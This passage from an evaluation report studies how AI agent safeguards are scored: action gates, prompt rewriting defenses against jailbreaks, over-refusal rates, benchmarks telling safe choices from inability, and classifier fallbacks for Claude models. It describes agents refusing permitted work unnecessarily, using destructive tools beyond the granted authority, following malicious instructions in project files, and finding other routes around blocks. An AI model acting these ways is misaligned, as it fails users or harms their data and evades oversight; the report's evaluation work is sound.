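| Information flow | 287 of 485 (59%) | about 76% | 10 of 287 (3%) | 33.2% |
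| Provenance | 151 of 485 (31%) | about 80% | 36 of 151 (24%) | 62.5% |

In runs without a block, the agent did nearly as well as it did with no gate (83.7%). Most of the lost utility therefore came from runs in which FORGE blocked something and the agent did not recover. Benign utility under the information-flow policy would have been about 45% instead of 33% if agents had recovered as often as they did under the provenance policy. The rest of the gap between the two policies comes mainly from how often each one blocked. Some blocked runs would have failed anyway, so measuring how many successes the gate prevented requires comparing each task with the gate on and off.

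The reason for a block affects whether the agent can recover from it. Under the information-flow policy, an agent that has read untrusted content usually cannot make a consequential action acceptable by asking the user or looking something up. Many rules in the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench instead require a step the agent can still take, such as checking a reservation or asking for confirmation. In the τ²-Bench runs where FORGE blocked an action, the agent still completed the task in 52 of 68 airline runs (76%) and 108 of 131 retail runs (82%).

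FORGE's gate raised utility in τ²-Bench's airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% across three models. The gain came from the 33 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something. Utility rose from 38.6% to 69.7% on these and stayed at 84.8% on the other 117. A forbidden cancellation or an unrequested bag can leave the records in the wrong state, so the agent fails the task, and blocking the action gives the agent another chance to complete the task correctly.

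An agent also needs to know why its action was blocked in order to recover. FORGE returns the reason and often a suggested next step. Liao and colleagues' gate, TraceGrant, distinguishes actions outside the task from actions that fit the task but lack evidence for some detail. If an agent tries to email a report before establishing who should receive it, the gate identifies the missing evidence so that the agent can look it up.

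Liao and colleagues report that these checks raised recovery from 75% to 80% on 20 cases designed to require it. The difference is one case, which is weak evidence that the feedback helped.

An evaluator also has to check the actions that follow a block. Ray's attack tests showed that an agent that finishes its task after a block may have found another way to break the rules.

### Removing steps from a plan

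Some gates edit the model's output instead of rejecting it. In SOCpilot, the models only draft plans, which a security analyst reviews before anyone acts on them. A program first removes steps that need approval but don't have it, such as disconnecting a computer from the network or restoring it to service. Barbieri and colleagues generated 800 plans, and the program removed a total of 466 steps from 56% of the plans.

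They then compared the edited plans with the steps human analysts had taken in the same incidents. Recall, the share of the analysts' steps that appear in the model's plan, did not fall. Precision, the share of the model's steps that the analysts had taken, rose in every condition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the rules in its prompt, precision rose from 67% to 93%.

Rescoring the edited plan is the right method, but the unchanged recall is weaker evidence than it appears. Of the 466 removed steps, 431 restored a computer to service. The analysts' records never include this step, so removing it could not lower recall. The other 35 disconnected a computer, which matches the number of times the models proposed this step when the analyst had not taken it. The experiment therefore shows that the program can remove unapproved steps without touching the others, but not what happens when it removes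 a step the task needs.

Barbieri and colleagues also considered marking the 466 steps for human approval instead of removing them. Recall again stayed the same, but precision was lower than with removal because the extra steps remained in the plan for the analyst to review. Evaluators should record such steps as escalated, since they are neither blocked nor approved.

### Rewritten requests and answers

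Other defenses rewrite the user's request. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defenses against prompts designed to make models produce harmful answers. One of them, back translation, reconstructs the user's prompt from the model's response to try to recover the real request when an attacker has disguised it.

Hong and colleagues measured the effect on legitimate users by running harmless tasks from two benchmarks, IFEval and FollowBench, with and without each defense. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. FollowBench tests requests with several constraints at once. The refusal figures below are averages over both benchmarks, and all changes are in percentage points.

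| Defense | Models | IFEval | FollowBench | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back translation | Six hosted models | −60.0 | −51.9 | +2.6 |
| Back translation | Five open-weight models | −39.2 | −47.6 | +4.2 |
| JailGuard | Six hosted models | −12.4 | −30.8 | +26.4 |

Back translation reduced task performance far more than JailGuard, which compares responses to altered versions of a prompt, but it caused about a tenth as many extra refusals on the hosted models. Even if every extra refusal had replaced a correct answer, refusals would explain only a few points of the loss. Most of the loss came from responses that looked like answers but no longer did what the user had asked. On multiple-choice questions, back translation lowered the hosted models' accuracy from 89.2% to 10.7% and raised refusals by 5.3 points.

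Back translation also cut the share of harmful outputs from 26.5% to 4.6% on the hosted models, though some of this drop may reflect lost ability rather than improved safety. On the open-weight models, a defense called PrimeGuard lowered the share of harmful outputs further than back translation did, from 37.9% to 6.9%, and its task scores fell less, by about 10 points on IFEval and 12 on FollowBench.

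Rewriting can also make an output less safe. One defense, RPO, adds optimized safety text to the prompt. According to the main automated judge, the share of harmful outputs rose from 37.9% to 41.2%, and on average 17.7% of the matched cases changed from safe to harmful. A second judge's ratings showed no clear overall change. An evaluator cannot assume that an output is compliant just because a safety component has processed it.

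### When refusals show the damage

Conversely, a defense can preserve a model's benchmark accuracy while making it refuse many ordinary requests. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defenses on six open-weight models. They used another language model to classify responses as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

One defense, a perplexity filter, rejects prompts whose wording is statistically improbable. It did not change accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K or the general knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro. But with the filter, the models fully refused 43% to 45% of everyday questions from the Open Assistant dataset, compared with 2% to 3% without it. Exam questions may have more predictable wording than everyday messages, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

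Zhang and colleagues recommend such filters for general-purpose assistants because they preserve accuracy and add little overhead. But the filter refused more than two in five everyday questions, which is hard to reconcile with that recommendation. It also lowered the share of unsafe requests that the models accepted by only 3.5 percentage points at most. However, that test used plainly worded requests, and perplexity filters are mainly designed to catch attacks that contain strings of gibberish.

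The three labels are useful because a partial refusal may still give the user what they need, so counting it as a full refusal understates utility, while counting it as an answer may overstate it. But the published partial-refusal rates are hard to interpret. For one defense on the model Phi, the full and partial rates total 111%, which suggests that the partial rate includes full refusals. For the perplexity filter on Mistral, the partial rate can't include full refusals, because it is 2.4% and the full rate is 43.3%.

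### How to score a transformed output

An evaluator should test a transformed output again, as if the system had produced it from scratch. This takes two checks on the version that reaches the user:

- For compliance, the evaluator checks the delivered version against the contract. A draft that broke a rule still counts as an attempted violation.
- For usefulness, the evaluator checks the delivered version against the user's original request. A good answer to a rewritten request may be useless to the person who asked the original one.

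Suppose a system with a gate receives 100 permitted requests. The gate lets 60 replies through unchanged, rewrites 30, and blocks 10. Of the 60 unchanged replies, 54 complete the task within the rules. Of the 30 rewritten replies, 12 complete the task within the rules, 15 comply but no longer help the user, and 3 help but still break a rule.

Joint success is 54 + 12 = 66%. An evaluator who looked only at blocks would report that 90% of users received a reply. One who assumed that every rewritten reply was useful and compliant would report 84% joint success. An evaluator who also kept the original drafts could check whether the 15 unhelpful replies were useful before the gate changed them.

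### Reviewing the blocks

Counts of false blocks can be wrong. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a gate combined with a sandbox, which limits where an agent can write files. A simulation of the sandbox denied 11 of 54 legitimate tasks, so the completion rate appeared to be 79.6%. Jing reviewed the denials and found that five were read-only operations that the simulation had misclassified as writes. The real sandbox would have allowed them, so the corrected completion rate is 48 of 54, or 88.9%.

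The other six denials would also occur in practice. Jing traces them to a mismatch between the gate, which allowed writing in both the workspace and the temporary folders, and the sandbox, which allowed it only in the session's working directory. Testing the gate alone would have missed this, because the gate blocked none of the 54 tasks.

Reviewing only the denials can raise the completion rate but not lower it. Reviewing a sample of the apparent successes too would show whether the simulation had allowed anything the real sandbox would deny. The number of tasks is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected false-block rate runs from 5% to 22%.

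### Errors in the contract

A gate can be sound and transparent with respect to its contract and still block legitimate work if the contract is too strict. If the contract is too loose, the gate will allow violations of what the user or company intended.

TraceGrant uses a language model to write a contract from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. The contract states which actions the agent may take, which steps it must take, where important details such as a recipient may come from, and what must be true when the task is complete. Liao and colleagues audited the contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks. One annotator wrote a reference contract for each task and a second checked it, both without seeing the generated version. The results were:

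- 86 contracts matched the reference.
- 6 differed in form but had the same effect.
- 5 were too strict.
- None was too loose.

None of the 97 contracts was loose, but the true rate of loose contracts on similar tasks could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. The annotators also relied partly on the benchmark's official solutions and scoring rules, which real users' requests don't include.

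The five strict contracts may have reduced utility. Benign utility was 85.3% with no defense and 80.7% with TraceGrant, a drop equivalent to four or five of the 97 tasks. Liao and colleagues do not report whether the agent failed on the tasks with strict contracts, so the similarity between the two counts may be a coincidence.

The gate's violation count would not have revealed these errors. TraceGrant had a violation rate of 0%, but a gate that blocks everything outside its contract will score close to zero when violations are measured against that same contract. The rate is still useful for comparing versions of the system. When the checks on individual actions were switched off but the contracts stayed in place, 64.8% of runs broke a requirement, while benign utility was 77.4%, only slightly lower than with the checks on.

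Palumbo and colleagues found a clearer case of strict rules blocking legitimate work. They had a language model translate the airline policy from τ²-Bench into formal rules five times, then tested each translation on three tasks not used to build it. Two translations each completed all 15 runs, matching the handwritten rules. The worst completed 10 and failed every attempt at one cancellation task.

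Most of the failures came from translations of the policy that wrongly required every customer to have an accepted reason for canceling, such as illness. Customers who rely on travel insurance need such a reason, but others can qualify without one, for example by canceling within 24 hours of booking.

Every translation had passed an earlier check that required its decisions to match a language model's judgments on recorded runs. Those recordings contained only three attempts to cancel, and the model had labeled all three as violations, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed. A test of a contract therefore needs actions the contract should allow as well as actions it should block.

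The handwritten airline rules also let some violations through. They require the customer's confirmation before a booking changes, but accept a confirmation from any earlier point in the conversation, even if it concerned a different reservation. They also omit the airline's rule that the agent may make only one tool call at a time. Without the gate, agents broke that rule in 34.5% of the turns in which they used tools; with the gate, they broke it in 34.0%. The benchmark does not score the rule either, so these violations appear in neither the gate's log nor the task score. Palumbo and colleagues found them by checking the runs against the original written policy.

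## Experiments that tell a safe choice from an inability to act

When a gate blocks a forbidden action, its log shows what the agent tried to do. A harmless run with no block is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognized a risk and held back, or it may have failed to find the right button. Counting violations scores both cases the same, which is one reason a weak agent can have a good record on prohibitions. Researchers have tried several ways to tell the two apart.

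### Three outcomes at a risky moment

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PhoneSafety, a benchmark for agents that operate smartphones. People carried out assigned tasks on real Android phones, producing 4,512 recordings from more than 130 Chinese apps. The researchers selected 700 moments when the next action could cause harm. In one, the user has asked for a song, and the screen shows a subscription page that requires payment before the download.

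At each moment, the agent receives the user's instruction, the recent actions, the current screen and the rules on what it may do without asking. It then proposes one action, which has one of three outcomes:

- A safe action takes the safe side of the decision, such as asking the user before paying.
- An unsafe action crosses the line, such as tapping the subscription button.
- Anything else counts as nothing useful, such as scrolling, tapping the wrong place or leaving the page.

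A program compares the action with one safe and one unsafe reference action for that moment. For actions such as asking the user, matching the type of action is usually enough. A tap must also land close to the right target. The program cannot score the reference actions for 16 moments, so the main results cover the other 684.

| Agent | Score on ordinary phone use | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Not unsafe | Safe share of relevant actions |
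|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 65.2% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 75.4% | 60.3% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 71.5% | 37.9% |
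| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 58.5% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM 9B took an unsafe action at only 9.5% of the moments. Scored only on avoiding harm, it would get 90.5%, second to Claude Opus 4.6 and ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it made a safe choice at only 19.0% of the moments and did nothing useful at the other 71.5%. It did nothing useful at any of the 77 moments involving traps such as deceptive screens, so it would score 100% for harmlessness there. Harmlessness that comes from inability may disappear as the agent gets better at using a phone.

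Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi 2.5 differ mainly in judgment. They took a relevant action, safe or unsafe, about equally often (65.8% and 61.8%), but Kimi's unsafe rate was three times Claude's. Claude made 141 more safe choices, and 139 of that difference came from cases that called for refusing a harmful instruction or asking the user to confirm. Each agent made 51 safe choices out of 77 on the traps.

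The last column of the table has the same weakness as an answered-only score, because each agent acts at a different set of moments. AutoGLM's 66.7% is calculated from 195 relevant actions. All 80 of those at moments that called for the user's confirmation were safe, but only 31 of the 95 at moments with harmful instructions were.

The scoring rules also affect how many failures are attributed to bad judgment rather than inability. When the safe response to a harmful instruction is to stop, any readable action that continues the task counts as unsafe, even an aimless tap. At other moments, an aimless tap counts as doing nothing useful. This difference may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found that unsafe actions were the more common failure on harmful instructions, while doing nothing useful made up 66% to 83% of failures at the other kinds of moment.

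### Does doing nothing useful show inability?

To test whether this third outcome reflects inability, Tang and colleagues removed the screenshot from 200 of the moments and ran five models on them. An agent that cannot see the screen should fail more often, but it has no reason to become more careful. The average results were:

| Input | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the screenshot | 51.7% | 13.0% | 35.3% |
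| Without the screenshot | 18.9% | 4.1% | 77.0% |

A score that counted only harm would have improved from 87.0% to 95.9%, even though the agents made far fewer safe choices. Removing the record of earlier actions had a smaller effect, raising the share of useless actions to 40.6%.

Other results show that inability is not the only cause of useless actions. In another test, the researchers changed the prompt so that agents could act directly when the user's instruction already authorized it. The share of useless actions rose from 38.0% to 51.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 but fell from 37.7% to 34.5% for GPT-5.5, although neither model's ability to read a screen had changed. Tang and colleagues say that the useless-action category combines language, familiarity with the apps, perception, aim and output format.

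Some reasonable actions also match neither reference. If the safe reference is a tap on "Cancel", an agent that asks the user instead gets no credit. Tang and colleagues found 98 such requests among 2,390 actions classed as useless. Counting them all as safe raised AutoGLM's safe rate from 19.0% to 23.5% and left the ranking of the agents unchanged.

Two human experts independently sorted a sample of outputs into the same three categories. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs and 85.0% of 40 borderline ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 and 0.75, respectively. The categories are therefore usable, but differences of a few percentage points between agents deserve caution.

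The benchmark tests single decisions, so it does not show whether an agent would recover from a mistake, stay safe over a long task or resist an attacker who adapts. It also covers only Chinese Android apps. Translating the instructions into English while leaving the screens in Chinese raised Gemini's unsafe rate from 7.5% to 20.5%, while its share of useless actions rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Language can therefore affect the choices an agent makes as well as its ability to act.

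### Safety scores that track general ability

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, reported that scores on many safety benchmarks track general capability. A better score on such a benchmark may show only that a model is more capable. PhoneSafety makes it possible to examine this for each part of a safety score. Across the eight agents, the score on ordinary phone use has these correlations:

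| Measure at risky moments | Correlation with ordinary phone use |
|---|---|
| Takes any relevant action | 0.91 |
| Takes the safe action | 0.62 |
| Takes the safe action, among relevant actions | 0.24 |
| Takes no unsafe action | −0.01 |

Tang and colleagues report the 0.91 and the 0.24, and the other two figures can be calculated from their published rates. The overall safe-action rate rises with ability partly because most safe actions require the agent to operate the phone.

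Tang and colleagues conclude from a correlation of 0.24 that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices. But the correlation rises to 0.71 without AutoGLM, which has the lowest general ability and took the fewest relevant actions, so the data do not show that ability and safe choices are unrelated. The comparison between Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 is better evidence that agents with similar ability can differ in how safely they choose. Their scores on ordinary phone use are almost equal, but 88.0% of Claude's relevant actions were safe, compared with 31.4% of MobileAgent's. However, the researchers allowed Claude a larger margin of error for taps in the ordinary tasks because its coordinates were consistently offset.

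### Pairing each harmful task with a harmless one

An evaluator can also check directly whether an agent had the skills for a harmful task. *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) pairs 250 harmful tasks for web agents with similar harmless ones. In one pair, the harmful task is to send a shop owner a blackmail message through a contact form, and the harmless task is to send a thank-you message through the same form.

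The normalized safety score is the share of pairs in which the agent did not complete the harmful task, counting only pairs in which it completed the harmless one. If an agent completes 100 harmless tasks and 30 of their harmful twins, its score is 70%, regardless of how many harmful tasks in other pairs it was too weak to complete.

This removes much of the credit for incompetence, but an agent that tries the harmful task and fails still counts as safe. Such failures were common among the agents of early 2025. GPT-4o attempted 68.7% of harmful tasks and completed 34.7%, so about half of its attempts failed. Tur and colleagues therefore also record whether the agent refused immediately, refused after starting, tried and failed, or succeeded.

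### Refusals when a safe way exists

A refusal can be a choice and still be the wrong one. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, tested 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks in isolated software projects. In some tasks, a project file contains malicious instructions. In others, the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut, or the files contain a warning that makes an ordinary request unsafe. Each of the 9,308 runs received one of six labels:

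| Label | What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful completion | The agent finished but caused harm | 41.6% |
| Accidental harm | It caused harm and did not finish | 21.9% |
| Late refusal | It recognized the risk after causing harm | 1.1% |
| Safe completion | It finished without harm | 20.7% |
| Safe refusal | It stopped for safety, with no clear safe way forward | 2.2% |
| Incapable | It caused no harm but failed, or refused unnecessarily | 12.5% |

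In one task, a user asks the agent to clear one project's old files from a shared machine. One tool quarantines only that project's files. A faster tool deletes the files of every project. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the task safely with the quarantine tool, while DeepSeek-R1 used the faster one. An agent that refused to use either tool would be labeled "incapable", because a safe way to do the job was available.

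Hu and colleagues first establish whether the run caused harm. If it did not, and the agent stopped for safety reasons, a language model judges whether the agent had a clear safe way to complete or advance the task. If so, the run's label changes from "safe refusal" to "incapable". This rule cannot change whether a run counts as harmful.

The reclassification counted 233 runs as failures that would otherwise have been among 439 safe refusals, so more than half of the harmless refusals were no longer credited as safe. Only 929 runs, or 10.0%, were ordinary failures, so the 12.5% failure rate overstates how often the agents were unable to do the work.

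One objection is that the rule builds a value judgment into the measure. A model that declines a task it could have done is overcautious rather than incapable. A hospital might accept some unnecessary refusals in exchange for fewer accidents, while a software company might not. The judge also receives evidence of the intended solution, while the agent has to work out that solution from the project files. Hu and colleagues openly describe the rule as a policy on safety and utility, and they test the alternative. Counting all 233 runs as safe refusals would lower the harmful rate from 73.8% to 71.8% and barely change the ranking of the models. Reporting unnecessary refusals as a separate category would let readers decide how to count them.

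A model can sometimes lower its harmful rate by refusing, although Hu and colleagues say that leaving incapable runs out of the rate prevents this. Suppose a model causes harm in 60 of 100 runs and completes the other 40 safely. If it instead refuses 20 of the runs in which it would have caused harm, and the judge calls those refusals unnecessary, those runs count as incapable and are left out. The harmful rate then falls from 60% to 50% (40 of 80). If the 20 refusals replace safe runs instead, the rate rises to 75% (60 of 80).

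A model's ability to act affects how often it causes harm, as results for two DeepSeek models show. The newer V3.2 was incapable in 13.8% of runs, compared with 26.1% for V3, and caused harm in about 69% of all runs, compared with 54% for V3. Excluding incapable runs raises the harm rates to 79.6% for V3.2 and 72.4% for V3, narrowing the gap from 15 percentage points to 7. Hu and colleagues suggest that better execution gives a model more opportunities to cause harm.

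Inability also depends on the agent program that runs the model. Hu and colleagues ran the same 100 tasks with three agent programs. DeepSeek-R1 was incapable in 4% of runs with one program, 39% with another and 50% with the third. Averaged over all 13 models, the share of incapable runs rose from 11.3% to more than 20% when the researchers replaced their own program with either alternative, while the share of safe outcomes stayed near 26%. An evaluator should therefore attribute a failure rate to the model and agent program together.

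### Finishing the task with too much authority

The shared-machine task also shows that a score based on refusals can miss harmful actions. Many safety tests give an agent credit for refusing a malicious request or complying with a harmless one. The request to clear old files was harmless, so an agent that complied by deleting every project's files would receive full credit.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, show that the score cannot measure how much authority an agent used, because it depends only on whether the agent refused and whether the request was malicious. Two agents that complete the same harmless request must therefore receive the same score, even if one used access to a single folder and the other used access to the whole account. Collecting more runs or labeling the requests more accurately would not distinguish them.

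Li and Zhao propose three separate measures:

- Competence is whether the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- Restraint is whether it stays within the authority the user granted.
- Resistance is whether it is free of control by an attacker.

Under this definition, a run is aligned only if it passes on competence, restraint and resistance. An unnecessary refusal fails on competence but can pass on the other two. These separate results describe an overcautious agent better than SABER's "incapable" label does, although the competence result alone doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task.

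*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, a position paper, draws on an earlier experiment in which agents used only the authority they needed, from start to finish, on fewer than 15% of requests, with no attacker involved. Li and Zhao attribute this partly to the design of tools. A narrow tool often requires more details, such as a folder name, than a broad one. The shared-machine task fits this explanation, because the destructive tool needed only the project's name, while the quarantine tool required the agent to read several notes first.

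They also argue that training a model cannot make its actions safe, because the text it receives does not contain the limits of its authority, so a gate that has those limits should check each action. This holds when the limits are missing, but deployers can often put them in the prompt. In AM-Bench, agents that received complete rules nearly always followed them. A gate is still useful for the remaining breaches and for agents that an attacker has misled.

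### When the test hides ability

An evaluator can also make the reverse error of concluding that a system lacks an ability it has. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that answer questions using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. The 30 questions involved tasks such as ranking countries or calculating a gap in unemployment, and the model attempted each question three times. In one condition, the model received a description of the dataset and could revise a failed program up to twice after reading the error messages.

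The output format required a structured answer with six named fields, but it did not specify how to label the countries in a ranking or whether to write a unit as a code or in words. The model labeled a country "geo", the name that Eurostat uses, but the checker accepted only "code". The model gave a unit as "CP_MEUR", but the checker required "million euro". The checker therefore marked answers with the right data, order and figures as wrong.

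| Version of the test | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete format, original scoring | 48 of 90 | 53.3% |
| Same outputs, with any label accepted in rankings | 67 of 90 | 74.4% |
| New run with the format fully specified | 69 of 90 | 76.7% |

The rescored outputs are the clearest evidence because only the checker changed, whereas the new run took place a day later and could also differ by chance. Rescoring accounts for 19 of the 21 additional correct answers, so most of the apparent inability came from the test. Meyer's principle that nobody may add conditions to a written contract also applies to automatic checkers.

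The incomplete format also changed a conclusion about the method. Under the original scoring, allowing revisions did not significantly improve accuracy over a single attempt (p = 0.22). After rescoring, the improvement was significant (p = 0.02). The format had lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points when revisions were allowed but by only 7 with a single attempt, which hid much of the difference between the two setups.

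The test software's safety filter caused a similar problem in the same study. Even with the complete format, it rejected 15 of the 90 single-attempt programs, all for importing a standard Python module called "sys". Necula counted these as failures, which gave an accuracy of 51.1% (46 of 90). Among the 75 programs that passed the filter, accuracy was 61.3%. Without the filter, accuracy could have been as high as 67.8%, if all the rejected programs were correct. Necula lists the rejections separately, so readers can see that they reflect the test software as well as the model.

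When the model could revise its programs, no run ended with the filter rejecting a program. Some of the improvement from 51.1% to 76.7% may therefore come from getting past the filter rather than from better statistics. A version that retried failed programs without seeing error messages also scored 76.7%, which supports the view that the extra attempts mattered more than the error messages.

### Removing a capability instead of refusing

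A developer can also lower a model's score on dangerous tasks by making it worse at them. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding.

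Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro isolates the effect of the cuts better than comparing with K3 would. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test.

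Removing a capability and training a model to refuse can lower a score by the same amount, but they give different protection. A refusing model may still have the skill, which an attacker could draw out with a different prompt. The difference matters especially for Kimi K3.1 Pro because Moonshot announced it as an open-weight model, with the weights due by November 4. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can retrain it to refuse less. If the skill is missing, the attacker has to teach it to the model, which generally takes suitable data and more effort.

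To tell a safe choice from an inability to act, an evaluator has to record refusals separately from failed attempts and test the model again with its tendency to refuse reduced. If the score rises sharply, the model had the capability but was refusing to use it. If the score hardly changes, the model probably lacks the skill, provided the change has not damaged its other abilities. Testing versions with and without the hacking material on ordinary programming tasks would also show whether removing it had made the model less useful to legitimate users.

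## How deployed models with blocking safeguards have been scored

Unlike Moonshot, Anthropic left the dangerous skills in its model when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and used classifiers to restrict access to them. These classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If one flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 does not answer it, but an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, may. The classifiers also look for attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's output and for work on building frontier AI models.

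Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the report on the company's own tests, also covers Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards for a small group of vetted partners. For everyone else, what happens after a flag depends on how they reach the model:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers and the app tells the user.
- In the API, the interface that developers' programs use, Anthropic blocks the request unless the developer has turned on fallback.
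- In some other Anthropic products, fallback is automatic, users cannot switch it off, and the software records an event each time.

Two evaluators can send the same tasks to "Claude Fable 5", and one may get refusals while the other gets answers from Opus 4.8.

### How a refusal becomes an ordinary zero

Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, says that when a request is stopped, the API returns a successful response, not an error, with no content and the stop reason "refusal". This report counts that response as a block because a gate, not the model, made the decision. Another field usually names the category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but it can be empty. A scoring program that reads only the text marks the blank answer wrong.

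Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), scores refused items by default. According to *Fallbacks*, part of the software's documentation, a refused item typically gets a zero that is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Evaluators can make Inspect raise an error instead, but the first refusal then stops the whole evaluation unless they also set it to continue after errors. The error setting can also apply to the model that grades the answers, since a grader can refuse too.

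Fallbacks leave a clearer trail, because the response names the model that answered and marks the point where one model took over from another. An evaluator can still misread the trail in several ways:

- After a fallback, the API sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. These turns have no handover marker, because no model declined them. Counting markers would miss them, but Inspect's own record includes them.
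- If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal instead, so a score with fallback can depend on how busy the service is.
- Inspect's automatic fallback works only through Anthropic's own API. On other cloud services Inspect ignores the setting, with a warning, and the same test produces refusals.
- Anthropic's guide shows the refusal category in the handover marker, while Inspect's documentation says that the category is unavailable once a fallback model has answered. Evaluators who need the reason for each block should check that their logs contain it.

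### Blended and separate scores for Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, tested Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on and counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. The blended score was 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, and put Fable 5 first, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions.

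On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the blended score was 53% and the fallback rate was 9%. Fable 5's own correct answers made up between 44% and 53% of all questions, depending on how many of the rerouted questions Opus 4.8 got right. That range is wider than Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, which was just over seven points. The blended score fairly describes what users of the Claude apps receive, but it isn't enough to determine how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.8.

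Vals AI, which also tests models independently, reported in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that it had used the same fallback because of frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity. It published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives both sets for two of the tests:

| Test | With fallback | Refusals as failures |
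|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (economically useful work) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Its index score hardly changed, because the classifiers block many science questions but little of the work the index measures.

The two GPQA scores also put bounds on how often the classifiers stopped Fable 5. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the 37.6-point difference between them, so the classifiers stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. They stopped at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test. The 55.6% score therefore mainly reflects how many questions Fable 5 was allowed to answer, rather than its knowledge of science.

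### Splitting the tasks by which model answered

Another approach is to report the rerouted tasks separately. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long professional tasks, such as preparing toolpaths for a milling machine or adjudicating chest X-rays. In their main results, Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which automatically switches to another model when a request is blocked, so the 22.0% combines results from both models.

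*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a split of this result. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, sometimes midway. The article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. These figures are inconsistent:

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

The rerouted share would have to be about 15% to produce 22.0%, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. The 35% may describe a different set of runs. Of the four figures, only the 22.0% appears in Sun and colleagues' main results table, so it is the safest to cite. It comes from an earlier version of the benchmark, however. The new version has 122 reference tasks, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark.

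To compare the two models fairly, an evaluator would also have to look up how Opus 4.8 did on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone.

In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark of how well models direct other models, the score listed under Fable 5 for one scenario comes entirely from Opus 4.8, the model it falls back to. Fable 5 fell back 124 times in total, and the fallbacks were concentrated in this scenario, which involves analyzing network traffic. The scenario also froze because of an unrelated software fault. The researchers then ran Opus 4.8 directly, which completed one round of six, and they disclose that they entered this result as Fable 5's.

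The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation. It objected to Anthropic's policy of keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private test questions.

### Three scores for Fable 5.1

Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on September 1, 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again reports scores with and without credit for fallback answers, and now also gives the number of tasks that needed a fallback. Vals AI used two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, so it can also decline a request.

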